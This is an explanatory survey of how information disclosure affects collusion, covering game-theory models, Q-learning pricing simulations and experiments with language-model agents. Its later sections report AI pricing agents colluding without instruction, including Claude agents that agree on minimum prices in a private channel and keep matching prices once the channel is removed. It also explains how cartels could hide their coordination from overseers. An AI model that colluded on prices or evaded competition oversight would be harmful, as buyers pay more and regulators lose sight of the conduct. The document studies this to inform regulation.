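The argument concerns cartels that follow the home-market principle, under which each firm sells only in its own territory. Suppose firm A's home is the north and firm B's is the south, and each has ten buyers at home. Demand is strong or weak with equal probability, and buyers pay up to 10 when it is strong and up to 7 when it is weak. Serving a home buyer costs 4, and serving a buyer in the other region costs 5. Each firm knows the demand at home and charges 10 or 7 accordingly, which earns it 45 a day on average.

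If A invades the south without knowing the demand there, it has two reasonable options. A price just below 7 wins all ten buyers for certain and earns about 20. A price just below 10 wins them only if demand is strong, and earns about 25 on average. If A knows the demand in the south, it can wait for a strong day, charge just below 10, and earn about 50, which doubles its gain from cheating.

If B always notices an invasion and responds with a price war that leaves A with nothing from then on, A loses 45δ/(1 − δ) in future profit. This loss exceeds 25 if δ is above 0.36, but exceeds 50 only if δ is above 0.53. Sellers whose discount factor lies between these values can divide the market as long as neither knows the other's demand, but the arrangement would collapse if an industry body began to send them regional forecasts.

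In Sugaya and Wolitzky's model, a firm's past prices and sales help a rival predict its current demand, because demand persists. They prove that, under certain conditions, firms with more precise information about rivals must be more patient to sustain the home-market arrangement. The conditions are that a firm can detect any entry into its home market and does not need data from other markets to set its price at home. In their main version, firms also observe one another's costs. These conditions remove the usual benefits of information to a cartel, so more precise information only makes collusion harder to sustain.

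Kandori's result is consistent with this one. When all behavior depends on public signals, colluders can agree to ignore some of a signal's detail, and that detail is then useless to a cheater because nobody else's behavior depends on it. In the home-market case, B's price depends on something B knows about the south. A cannot credibly promise to ignore what it learns about that, because the promise would matter only when A was planning to cheat. Whether more information helps a cartel therefore depends on what the information is about and who else acts on it.

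Real cartels probably face both effects. Sugaya and Wolitzky give an example in which better information makes an invasion both easier to detect and more profitable. In this example, collusion is easiest at an intermediate level of precision, because invaders often escape notice when there is no information and can choose the best moment to invade when there is full information. Elsewhere, they found that full observation is best for colluders under certain conditions, which some standard models with linear demand satisfy.

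Privacy can help sustain collusion even when demand never changes. Suppose A must sometimes charge a low price in its home market to deter B from entering, and will do so only if it can charge a high price the next day. If B could see A's prices, it would enter on the high-price days. But if a go-between tells A to alternate between high and low prices, and doesn't tell B whether the high prices fall on odd or even days, B thinks a high price is only 50% likely on any given day and stays out. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149. They say a more complicated arrangement would widen the range, but this example shows little more than that the effect can occur.

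Their evidence from actual cartels is suggestive. The European copper plumbing tube cartel, which ran from 1988 to 2001 and protected its members' home markets, at first collected each producer's deliveries by country in a spreadsheet. It later switched to a statistical bureau that returned only totals, even though its means of exchanging information had improved. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on such totals followed the home-market principle, compared with ten of 20 others. The difference is not statistically significant, and cartels may use totals simply because firms are more willing to hand over data that their rivals will not see.

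### What a total reveals

The cartels that shared totals still wanted some information. Sugaya and Wolitzky cite several papers, including one from 2016 by Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna, which show that firms may need to communicate to collude when they observe each other poorly enough. Communication can make up for an imprecise signal.

In the two-seller model of price wars, sellers can detect undercutting by exchanging only aggregate data. Suppose a trade association announces total sales every evening. If B sold nothing, a total of zero means there were no buyers, while a total of ten means A undercut B. The sellers no longer have to punish each other for days without buyers, and with α at 0.1 the value of colluding rises from 231 back to 270.

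With two sellers, each can work out the other's sales by subtracting its own from the total. With ten sellers in ten regions, the total could reveal that somebody had cut prices without showing any of them which region was worth entering. This may be close to what a cartel wants, so an overseer can't assume that aggregate data are harmless.

The total is useful only if sellers report their sales truthfully, and a seller that had secretly cut its price would want to report that it had sold nothing. Sugaya and Wolitzky note that this is why the outside bodies that supported the vitamins, plasterboard and citric acid cartels audited the members' sales. AI agents that report to a common platform might not need such an audit if the platform recorded their sales directly.

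### Keeping the winning bid secret

A cartel can also hide its plans from its members. *The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2026) studies a Japanese bidding ring, a group of contractors who decided among themselves who would win each public contract. When the ring feared defection, it did not tell the designated losers what the winner would bid.

Suppose a town will pay up to 10 for a job that would cost any contractor 4. The contractors in a bidding ring take turns winning, and it is A's turn. If everyone knows that A will bid 10, B can bid slightly less and earn almost 6. Now suppose the ring's organizer tosses a coin to decide whether A bids 10 or 7, and tells only A the result. B can bid just below 7 and win for certain, earning about 3. B can also bid just below 10 and win half the time, which again earns about 3 on average. A's average profit is 4.5. A known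 bid of 8.5 would give A the same profit, but B could then earn about 4.5 by undercutting it.

As with the private advice in Chicken, the arrangement works because B does not know what A has heard. But A would rather bid 10 whatever the coin shows, so in this example the organizer would also need to see the winning bid afterwards and be able to punish A for ignoring the instruction.

A regulator who looked for suspiciously stable prices would miss a ring like this, because its winning bids would vary at random. An unusual remedy would be to require the ring's members to share more information, which would make cheating on the ring more attractive. The ring would then have to lower its bids or offer its members more in the future.

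### An intermediary that chooses what to disclose

An intermediary that sees more than the sellers do can decide what each of them learns. Shared pricing software, which has been the subject of lawsuits in the United States, might do this for many competitors at once. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) ask what information such an intermediary would disclose to maximize the sellers' joint profit.

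In a model that Julio Rotemberg and Garth Saloner published in 1986, sellers observe one another's past prices and know the current demand, which varies at random. They are most tempted to undercut when demand is strong, because undercutting then brings a larger immediate gain, while expected future demand is unchanged. To remove the temptation, they have to agree on a lower price during booms, which results in price wars.

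For example, suppose two sellers have no costs, and buyers purchase s − p units at a price of p. Demand s is 8, 10 or 14 with equal probability, and the discount factor is 0.56. A monopolist would charge half of s. If the sellers know s, they can sustain the monopoly price when s is 8 or 10. When s is 14, the monopoly price of 7 would bring in a total profit of 49, and either seller would undercut the other to get all of it. They can then sustain a total profit of at most about 30, by cutting the price to 2.67.

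Now suppose only an intermediary sees s, and it announces "weak" on weak days and "not weak" on all others. After "not weak", the sellers expect s to average 12, and charge 6. A seller that undercuts expects to earn 36 at once but loses its share of all future profits, and that loss is just enough to deter it.

| Demand | Monopolist's price | Colluding sellers who know demand | Colluding sellers with the intermediary |
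|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (8) | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Medium (10) | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Strong (14) | 7 | 2.67 | 6 |

The sellers' average joint profit rises from 23.7 to 29.3. Consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers are willing to pay and what they pay, falls from about 28 a day to 16. On medium days, buyers pay slightly more than a monopolist would charge. The intermediary accepts this because mixing medium days with strong days lets it avoid the price war. It could do a little better by sometimes announcing medium days too.

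Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that when the sellers' products are identical, the sellers generally do best if the intermediary discloses demand only when it is below some cutoff, and always recommends the monopoly price given what they have been told. If the monopoly price rises with demand, this policy harms consumers, because the price at every level of demand is at least as high as it would be if the sellers knew everything.

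The Japanese ring similarly restricted its members' information about costs. Before the ring bid on its largest construction project, its director told members he would collect the detailed plans the town had given them, so that they would find it harder to estimate the cost and therefore to defect. The ring did this only for that project, where the temptation to defect was presumably greatest.

Earlier research gave regulators some reason not to worry about software that predicts demand, because better predictions can set off more price wars and benefit buyers if the software tells sellers everything it learns. An intermediary that discloses selectively would withhold the predictions that set off price wars. Sugaya and Wolitzky find that making such an intermediary more accurate harms consumers when demand is linear, as in the example. They also find a case in which accuracy helps consumers,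 when the uncertainty is about a production cost that all sellers share. The effect on consumers is the same as if a monopolist became better informed, which can help or harm them.

The assumptions about the intermediary matter too. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention Joseph Harrington's argument that a company selling pricing software may want to maximize the gap between the profits of clients and non-clients, rather than its clients' joint profit, because that gap determines what a seller will pay for the software. In another recent model, by Harrington and Juan Ortner, demand varies from seller to seller but evens out in total, and full disclosure is best for the colluders. Sugaya and Wolitzky's own result also changes if the sellers' products differ. The intermediary then generally conceals demand only in a middle range, and discloses the strongest demand even though the sellers must cut their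 prices below the monopoly level.

The model with a disclosing intermediary makes price wars harder to interpret for an overseer who has only price records. Like Green and Porter's model, it predicts low prices when demand is weak and high, steady prices otherwise. In Green and Porter's model, the low prices are a punishment, and collusion is least successful after demand has been weak. With a disclosing intermediary, sellers charge the full monopoly price when demand is weak and charge less than that only when demand is strong. An overseer could in principle tell the two apart by estimating what a monopolist would have charged, but this requires good data on demand, and the intermediary may be the only party that has it.

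An overseer with power over the intermediary could instead dictate what it discloses, though full disclosure is not necessarily best for buyers. With linear demand, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that consumers do best if the sellers learn only whether demand is above or below a cutoff, set so that news of high demand starts a price war. In the example, the intermediary would announce only strong days. The sellers then charge 4.50 on weak and medium days and about 2.62 on strong ones, and consumer surplus is 28.7, slightly more than the 28.2 under full disclosure.

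## Simulations with learning algorithms under different degrees of observation

In the theory of repeated games, sellers understand their market and can work out whether a price cut is worth the punishment that would follow. Learning algorithms start without this understanding, but in simulated markets they can still learn to keep prices high.

Most of these studies use Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table with a score for each action in each situation, such as each price A could charge after each pair of prices yesterday. After every round it updates one score:

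new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score in the next situation).

Here α is the learning rate and δ is the discount factor. Suppose both sellers charged 10 yesterday, and A's score for charging 8 in that situation is 500. A charges 8 and earns 40, but the best score in the next situation is only 420, because B tends to respond to cuts. With α at 0.15 and δ at 0.95, the score falls to 0.85 × 500 + 0.15 × (40 + 0.95 × 420), or about 491. Over many rounds, A can learn that cuts don't pay, without any notion of a threat. The algorithm usually takes the action with the best score but sometimes picks one at random to learn more, less often as time passes.

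### Learners that see each other's prices

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) simulated two Q-learning algorithms selling competing products. Each algorithm chose from 15 prices, ranging from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and saw both prices from the previous round. Each therefore had 3,375 scores to learn, one for every price it could choose after each of the 225 possible pairs of previous prices. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions per experiment and normally ended a session once neither algorithm's strategy had changed for 100,000 rounds.

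The profit gain is 0% if the sellers earn what they would in one-shot competition and 100% if they earn as much as a monopolist. It averaged 85% in the main experiment. It stayed between 70% and 90% across a wide range of learning and exploration rates, and fell to 64% with three sellers and 56% with four.

High profits could mean that the algorithms had failed to learn how to compete. To test this, Calvano and colleagues forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single round. If both had been charging 1.78, for example, the other algorithm cut its own price by about 13% in the next round, however large the original cut was. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven rounds. The original cut was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases, and typically reduced the discounted profit of the algorithm that made it by 3% or 4%. After a small cut, both prices dropped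 further before they recovered, which is hard to explain if they were just drifting back to their old level.

The researchers also removed the conditions that make punishment possible. Algorithms with no memory of past prices earned only modest gains, as did short-sighted ones. With δ at 0.35, the profit gain was 16%, and up to 12 percentage points of that could have come from the limited list of prices. In this market, at least, the algorithms learned to compete roughly as theory predicts when those conditions were missing.

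### Learners that see only a noisy market price

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, then tested the algorithms in a market like Green and Porter's, where demand is random and firms can't observe each other's output. Each algorithm chose its output based only on the last market price.

The profit gain was still 76%. In Green and Porter's model, firms end a price war after an agreed number of periods, but an algorithm that remembers only the last price cannot count periods. The algorithms instead learned to produce more the lower the last price had been. A sharp fall in price, whether caused by low demand or by cheating, led to a large increase in output. The price then recovered slightly, the next response was milder, and the price war faded out.

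To separate the effect of poor observation from that of random demand, the researchers ran all four combinations.

| What each algorithm sees | Profit gain with steady demand | Profit gain with random demand |
|---|---|---|
| Both firms' last outputs | 84.2% | 79.7% |
| Only the last market price | 89.6% | 76.3% |

Random demand lowers the profit gain by 4.4 points when the algorithms see each other's outputs and by 13.4 points when they see only the price. The difference of about 9 points is the effect of not being able to tell what the rival did. With much larger swings in demand, the profit gain was still 72%. Less data does not always mean less collusion. When demand is steady (left-hand column), the price reveals the rival's output anyway, and the algorithms colluded more successfully when they saw only the price. Calvano and colleagues suggest that the algorithms may find a smaller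 table easier to learn or simpler strategies easier to coordinate.

The profit gain can overstate the effect on the firms. In this market, a monopoly would raise profits by only 12.5%, so a gain of 76% means profits about 9.5% above the competitive level. The effect on buyers is larger, since if output were steady, those profits would correspond to a price about a quarter higher than under competition.

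### AI traders with private information

In the working paper *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025) study a financial market with two AI speculators. In each period, the speculators learn what a short-lived asset will be worth at the end of that period, which other traders don't know. They place their orders at the same time as noise traders, who buy and sell at random. A market maker sees only the total of these orders and sets the price. Another group of investors ignores news about the asset's value and buys more when the price is below its usual level.

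A speculator that buys heavily on good news pushes up the price, which costs the other speculator money. Collusion here means that each speculator trades less on its information than it would under competition. The algorithms cannot see each other's orders, but they see the last period's price and what the asset turned out to be worth, so an unusually large price movement suggests somebody traded aggressively.

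When there is little noise trading and many investors ignore the news, the speculators learn something close to Green and Porter's trigger strategy. The researchers tested this by adding unexpected orders to the market after training. An order equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual trade had no effect on later behavior. Orders of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off aggressive trading of similar strength, which lasted about two periods. The speculators' profit gain was about 75%, and it fell to zero when the researchers retrained them without access to the last price. This is good evidence that the observed price sustained the collusion, since nothing else had changed.

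When there is a lot of noise trading, the price reveals too little about the other speculator for this to work. If the researchers force one speculator to trade aggressively, it profits at the other's expense and the other doesn't respond. Yet both still earn more than they would under competition, because of a bias in how they learn. Suppose A buys aggressively while the noise traders are also buying. The price jumps, A takes a large loss, and its score for aggressive buying drops so far that it rarely tries it again. If the noise traders had sold instead, A would have made a large profit and overrated the strategy, but would have kept using it until further results corrected the score. Bad luck therefore has a more lasting effect than good luck, especially for aggressive strategies. As a result, both speculators trade too cautiously, which raises both their profits.

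Dou and colleagues call the first mechanism "artificial intelligence" and the second "artificial stupidity". Additional noise weakens the first and strengthens the second, so the profit gain is high when there is very little noise, falls as noise increases, and then rises again. The speculators' patience matters for the first mechanism but has little effect on the second. If few investors ignore the news, only the second appears, even when there is very little noise. The market maker then focuses on estimating the asset's value, so the speculators have to trade cautiously to hide their information, and the price reveals too little about what each of them did.

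Under both mechanisms, prices are less informative when there is more collusion. The paper's formulas give a rough size for this effect. Suppose the news makes the asset worth 1 more than usual. With many investors who ignore the news, two competing speculators push the price up by 2/3 on average, while a cartel would push it up by only 1/2. If the price rises by f, the speculators' joint profit is proportional to f(1 − f), which is 0.222 under competition and 0.25 for a cartel. A profit gain of 75%, meaning 75% of the way from competitive to cartel profit, gives 0.243, so f is about 0.58. By this estimate, which assumes steady trading, the price reflects 58% of the news instead of 67%.

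In an earlier version of the paper, Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) point out a paradox in the first mechanism. Speculators need informative prices to detect aggressive trading, but being able to detect it makes collusion possible, which makes prices less informative.

### The dispute over whether this is collusion

In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, Brown (2025) objected in August 2025 that the researchers were misusing the word "collusion". Collusion means a secret agreement, with a suggestion of wrongdoing, but the researchers state in their abstract that there was no agreement, communication or intent. Brown counts 322 uses of "collusion" and its variants in the paper's 44 pages.

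Dou and colleagues define collusion by behavior instead. Their definition requires that the traders earn more than they would in one-shot competition, and that each could gain in the short term, at the others' expense, by deviating. They accept that legal definitions usually depend on intent, but argue that this leaves a gap in the law, because the harm to other traders is much the same without intent.

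Brown's point about ordinary usage is reasonable, but the title's claim that this is just how markets work is harder to defend for the trigger strategies. With these strategies, the speculators earn more than traders with the same information would earn by competing in the same market, because each would respond to aggressive trading by the other. The extra profit disappears without the price they respond to.

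The objection is stronger against the second mechanism, biased learning. The behavioral definition would cover two sellers who both charged 10 because neither had ever thought of charging 8. Calvano and colleagues use a narrower definition, under which high prices count as collusion only if a scheme of rewards and punishments supports them. Dou and colleagues acknowledge that biased learning may not meet it.

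The distinction also affects how long the high profits are likely to last. If punishment supports them, a smarter rival has little to gain by undercutting. If they result from a mistake, a firm with better software could exploit it, and Calvano and colleagues expect firms to drop algorithms that perform badly. Dou and colleagues reply that a firm that upgrades may provoke its rivals to do the same, until nobody makes much money. When they let the speculators learn how sophisticated their own learning should be, the speculators sometimes settled on less advanced versions, even though either could have gained by upgrading alone. Profits that result from a mistake are therefore less fragile than they look, but this depends on rivals noticing an upgrade and catching up, and a firm that kept a better algorithm to itself for long enough might still gain.

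### High prices with no sight of rivals

Two learners can also reach high prices when neither observes anything about the other. *The Illusion of Collusion* studies algorithms that observe only their own profits in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Identical deterministic learners always end up colluding, but many randomized learners never collude in the long run.

Suppose our two sellers, A and B, run the same program from the same starting point, and the program contains no randomness. They charge the same price and earn the same profit on the first day, so they make the same choice as each other on every later day. Because neither ever charges 8 while the other charges 10, each finds that 10 earns 30 and 8 earns 20, and settles on 10. Neither program has any information showing that it could earn 40 by undercutting, or that it has a rival.

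Now suppose each seller keeps experimenting at random, independently of the other. If B charges 10 on a share q of days, A earns 30q on average by charging 10 and 20 + 20q by charging 8. Charging 8 earns more whatever q is, so a seller that weighs all its experience equally will eventually learn to charge 8. The price was high in the deterministic case because the sellers always made identical choices, so neither observed what undercutting would earn.

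Something similar can happen even when the learners aren't identical. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza showed that algorithms' estimates can become linked through shared outcomes, an effect the researchers call coupling. The shared history of profits is then a coupling signal, even though neither algorithm uses it to send a message or make a threat.

Suppose A and B each keep one score for charging 10 and one for charging 8, with no memory of past prices. After each day, they move the score of the price they charged 10% of the way toward the profit they earned. Suppose both start with a score of 25 for charging 10 and an inflated score of 35 for charging 8. Both charge 8 and earn 20, so the score for 8 falls each day while the score for 10 stays at 25. After 11 days, the score for 8 has dropped to 24.7, so both switch to 10. They then earn 30, and their score for 10 starts to rise.

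Occasional experiments need not break this pattern. Suppose the score for 10 is close to 30, and A tries 8 for a day and earns 40. Its score for 8 rises only to about 26.2, so it goes back to charging 10. B earns nothing that day, and its score for 10 falls to about 27, still above its 24.7 for 8. Several experiments close together could make the sellers return to 8. In Banchio and Mantegazza's analysis, coupling likewise leads to periodic coordination, not necessarily to a permanently high price.

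The pattern depends on each seller updating only the score of the price it charged. Suppose each seller also learned what the price it didn't charge would have earned, and updated both scores equally. Charging 8 would have earned at least 10 more every day, whatever the rival charged, so the score for 8 would soon stay higher and both sellers would compete by charging it. Banchio and Mantegazza show that feedback of this kind can remove the coupling.

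These results seem to conflict with the modest gains that Calvano and colleagues found for algorithms with no memory, and with the fall to zero when the AI speculators could no longer observe the last price. But the studies use different markets and learning rules. Whether algorithms without memory reach high prices seems to depend on how they explore and how they weigh their experience, so results for one algorithm are weak evidence about another. Dou and colleagues also criticize much of the earlier work on high profits without punishment because it studied learners with simplified abilities, although their own second mechanism appears in algorithms that do take the future into account.

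### What hiding prices would achieve

An overseer might try to prevent algorithmic collusion by hiding rivals' prices. This could work well if punishment supports the high prices, as it did with the AI speculators in a quiet market. But sellers may infer enough from what remains visible to keep colluding. In the quantity-setting simulation, the algorithms lost only about 9 points of profit gain when they had to rely on the market price. Hiding rivals' prices would also not change the behavior of two identical learners that never use them.

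Limiting what sellers can observe could even backfire. In the trading simulation, moderate noise in the price reduces collusion, but a lot of noise biases learning and profits rise again. Hiding rivals' prices could also deprive a seller of the information it needs to work out what a different price would have earned, and having that information breaks the coupling. But giving it to sellers who can punish each other would help them detect a price cut. An overseer would therefore need to know which mechanism is at work before changing what sellers can see.

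The forced price cut is a useful test if the overseer can run copies of the sellers' software. If rivals respond with a price war, limiting what they observe might help. If they don't respond, the overseer could check whether the sellers use the same learning rule and whether they experiment independently. Dou and colleagues note that both kinds of collusion are easier when the sellers' algorithms are similar, though similarity isn't strictly necessary, and that sellers with a common software supplier could end up with similar algorithms even if nobody intended it.

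### From simulations to deployed systems

Learning time is the most obvious obstacle. At mid-range settings, Calvano and colleagues' price-setting algorithms took about 850,000 rounds to settle, although prices began to rise much earlier. That many rounds would take more than 2,300 years at one price a day, or about a year and seven months at one price a minute. The AI speculators took between 20 million and 50 billion periods, which would be between six hours and 19 months of continuous trading at one trade every millisecond.

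Firms can avoid much of this delay by training their software before they use it, and Dou and colleagues report that hedge funds often train trading algorithms in simulated markets. But competing firms would presumably train separately, while the algorithms in these studies learned against the same opponents they later faced. Calvano and colleagues found that the strategies varied widely between sessions and depended on the two algorithms' shared history. A strategy learned against one opponent might not work against an unfamiliar one, so high profits in these simulations don't show that separately trained algorithms would collude when they first interact.

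Simulated markets differ from real ones in other ways that affect how well they predict collusion. The simulated sellers face few rivals and a market whose rules never change, and Q-learning is much simpler than many current systems. However, Dou and colleagues found that giving the speculators a longer history of prices and orders strengthened collusion through price triggers, and their results held when the market maker was also a learning algorithm. Sellers that run on language models may already know what a price war is before their first sale, so the slow learning in simulations is weak evidence about them. Studies of petrol stations with pricing software examine real markets, but researchers there usually cannot force a price cut or change what information the software receives.

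## Experiments on coordination between language-model agents

Unlike Q-learning algorithms, language models learn from text that describes price wars, cartels and standard games from game theory, so they may be able to coordinate from the first round. Researchers have tested language-model agents with different amounts of shared information. In some experiments the agents know only that they face a copy of themselves, and in others they can talk freely.

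### Copies that cannot communicate

Hofstadter's superrational agent cooperates with an exact copy because it expects the copy to make the same choice. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models in one-shot games between independent copies of the same model. The copies could not exchange messages or remember earlier games, but the researchers told each copy that the others ran on the same model. In the two-player games, each copy saw the payoffs and stated its probability of choosing each of its two to ten actions. The full benchmark contains about 53,000 games.

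The score compares the players' joint payoff with a Nash equilibrium in which both use the same strategy (the worst one, if there are several). That equilibrium scores 0, the best possible joint payoff scores +1, and the worst scores −1. A result above the equilibrium scores

(achieved − equilibrium) / (best − equilibrium),

and a result below it scores

(achieved − equilibrium) / (equilibrium − worst).

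In the game of Chicken between our two sellers, A and B, each earns an average of 4.67 in the equilibrium where both choose at random, for a joint payoff of 9.33. The best joint payoff is 12, when both launch small, and the worst is 0, when both launch large. A pair with an average joint payoff of 11 would score (11 − 9.33)/(12 − 9.33), or about 0.63. In the one-off pricing game, a score of +1 would mean that both sellers charge 10, so a high score is not always good for everyone else.

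Two of the 13 models were recent ones that companies run on their own servers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 1.00 in five of the seven types of two-player game. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 0.86 and 1.00 in four types, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the other three, which included the prisoner's dilemma. The other 11 were smaller open-weight models, which anyone can download. Most of them scored between 0.2 and 0.65 in the prisoner's dilemma, and larger ones did not consistently score higher than smaller ones.

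Several open-weight models scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. Suppose A and B can each open in the north or the south, and earn something only if they choose different regions. If both run on a model that always picks the first region listed, they choose the same region every time and score −1. If each tosses its own coin, they choose different regions half the time and score 0.

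If two copies receive the same information and each independently picks the north with probability p, they choose different regions with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, the rate they would get by flipping a coin. GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in games of this type, so something must have distinguished its copies. Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the open-weight models' failures to the lack of a player number that could break the tie. But they queried the copies as Player 1 and Player 2, and the better models may have used those labels. Deployed copies would often have similar distinguishing information, such as the names of the companies they work for.

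Larger groups did worse. The researchers left the two hosted models out of the team games to save money. Most of the open-weight models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of team game with three actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a similar failure among agents that had to share a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents flooded the system with automatic requests, and in one run it accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

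The researchers always told the models that they were facing copies of themselves, so the benchmark cannot measure how much this knowledge helps. In a prisoner's dilemma, a model that cooperates with everyone would score as high as one that cooperates because it knows it faces a copy.

### Partners without a shared convention

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, varied both the partner and what the models knew about it. In one game, Alice sees either a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. Alice can switch on a light, which is free, or pay 5 to remove a wall so that Bob can see the animal. The pair gains 10 for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Either player can also opt out for a small reward.

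The light helps only if both players agree on what it means. If Bob reads it correctly with probability p, relying on it earns 10p − 10(1 − p) on average, while removing the wall earns 5 for certain. Alice should therefore use the light only if p is above 0.75, and two strangers without a convention should remove the wall.

Many models used the light anyway. Gemini 3 Pro consistently switched it on for a cat, which worked when its partner was another copy of itself. But in one game its partner was GPT-5.2, which took the light to mean a dog. Each model described its own interpretation as the natural one in its written reasoning. Pairs of different models scored well below the guaranteed 5. Two smaller models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B-Think, usually removed the wall.

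Coordination got worse when the researchers told the models that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 removed the wall only about 5% of the time, down from about 75%. The rest of the time, it switched on the light whichever animal it saw, so Bob could not tell from the light which animal it had seen.

This result is consistent with the high scores in the McGill benchmark. When two copies have to make the same choice, they face the same question, and similar reasoning tends to give the same answer. In the game with the light, Alice has to choose a signal and Bob has to interpret it. Bob's interpretation matches Alice's meaning only if the model has a stable convention that covers both roles, and knowing that the partner is a copy does not create one.

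A shared text can help models coordinate. When Hayler and colleagues gave every model the same short statement of general principles for coordination, the models consistently chose the safe option and earned 5. Without the statement, more capable models did not always coordinate better. Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 removed the wall more often when they reasoned for longer, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol did so far less often than GPT-5.2. The theory of program equilibrium assumes that players can read each other's programs, but the models could not do this in either experiment.

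### Sellers that see only past prices

Experiments on pricing by language models mostly build on Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), who put two sellers run by GPT-4 into the simulated market that Calvano and colleagues had used for Q-learning. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026), each seller received an instruction to maximize long-run profit, a table of recent prices and its own short notes from earlier rounds. The sellers could not exchange messages, and nobody suggested that they coordinate. Their prices quickly rose above the competitive level, by 30% to 40% according to *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). The sellers' notes often mentioned a wish to avoid price wars.

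The GPT-4 sellers reached this result within 300 rounds, which is less than a year at one price a day. That speed matters because, as *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes, earlier pricing algorithms often needed long training and competitors might have been able to exploit them.

In that experiment, both sellers ran on the same model. Competing companies may well buy pricing software built on different models, so Lee put four sellers in each market and varied the mix of models. Lee used cheap models from four providers: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek Flash. In each round, a seller saw all four sellers' prices from the last 20 rounds, its own sales and profits, and its latest notes. The instructions did not mention coordination or undercutting, and the sellers never learned how demand worked.

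Each unit cost 1 to supply. One-shot competition would lead to a price of 1.33, and a monopolist would charge 2.05. If all four charged 2.05, each would earn 0.20 a round, but a seller that cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave its rivals with 0.08 each. Lee ran each of 11 mixes 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The collusion index in the table is the profit gain from the earlier simulations, written as a fraction instead of a percentage. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of the last 50 rounds.

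| Sellers in the market | Collusion index | Average price | Settled runs out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | 1.91 | 19 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | 2.29 | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | 1.51 | 14 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | 2.62 | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | 2.08 | 20 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | 1.82 | 14 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | 1.56 | 16 |
| Two Claude, two GPT | −0.04 | 1.55 | 3 |
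| One of each | 0.02 | 1.41 | 5 |

The four GPT sellers had the lowest index and the highest average price. In 14 of the 20 runs, their prices gradually rose to between 2.8 and 3.2, far above the monopoly price. Profits collapsed because so many buyers left. An overseer who measured collusion only by profit would have mistaken this market for a competitive one.

Gemini sellers sometimes made a similar mistake. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00, and in four of the 20 all-Gemini runs the price stayed there. In their notes, the sellers described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Under Lee's demand formula, each seller's profit at that price is about 0.034 a round, less than half of what it would earn under ordinary competition. A seller that cut its price to 2.00 while the others stayed at 3.00 would have earned about 0.49. The threat of a return to competition can't explain why no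 seller cut its price, because competition would have raised their profits.

### What keeps the prices high

Lee's data suggest that even the more profitable markets depended less on punishment than markets with Q-learning sellers. In the first 30 rounds, Gemini and Claude sellers lowered their prices after about half of all new undercuts by a rival. Later, Gemini sellers did so only 22% of the time and Claude sellers 18%, and both rarely changed their prices at all. The visible prices seem to have helped the sellers settle on a common level, but the sellers did little to defend it afterwards.

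These markets may therefore fall outside Calvano and colleagues' narrower definition of collusion, which requires punishment. But Lee did not force a trained seller to cut its price sharply, and a seller that ignores a one-cent cut might still respond to a large one. Lee also did not run markets in which the sellers couldn't see one another's prices, so we don't know how high prices would have been without that information.

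Some sellers already profited from this passivity. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, DeepSeek charged 1.79 on average and Gemini 1.85. DeepSeek's collusion index was 0.87 and Gemini's was 0.59. Gemini opened higher and helped keep the market price up, while DeepSeek charged slightly less and took more of the sales. Lee points out that a regulator looking for the seller that gained most would find a follower rather than a leader.

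Mixing models did not reliably lower prices. The average index was 0.31 in mixed markets and 0.40 in single-model markets, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Markets that included Gemini tended to be more collusive than markets with only its partner models, but most differences between particular mixes are also too uncertain to rely on. The clearest difference was in the market with one seller of each kind, which was less collusive than the single-model average.

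The effect on stability is much clearer. Only 11 of 100 runs with GPT sellers settled, compared with 102 of 120 without them, and two GPT sellers were enough to keep most markets from settling.

Lee also reviews two experiments in which sellers chose quantities instead of prices. Lin and colleagues found that two GPT sellers divided two products between themselves without exchanging any messages. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues found that pairs of models from different providers colluded about as much as pairs of the same model. A regulator therefore can't assume that sellers will compete just because their models come from different providers.

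### Adding a channel for messages

Anthropic put between three and eight Claude agents in a pricing game in which each paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximize its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, one proposed in the first round that they avoid a price war and divide up the market. By the third round, they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. The researchers then removed all direct communication, but the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public board of listings.

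Anthropic describes this as continued collusion, but identical prices alone are weak evidence of collusion. If the sellers' products were interchangeable, competition would also drive them to the same price, just above 10. Anthropic does not report how high the matched prices were or how many times it ran the game. The agreements in the private channel are much clearer evidence, because the agents stated what they were doing.

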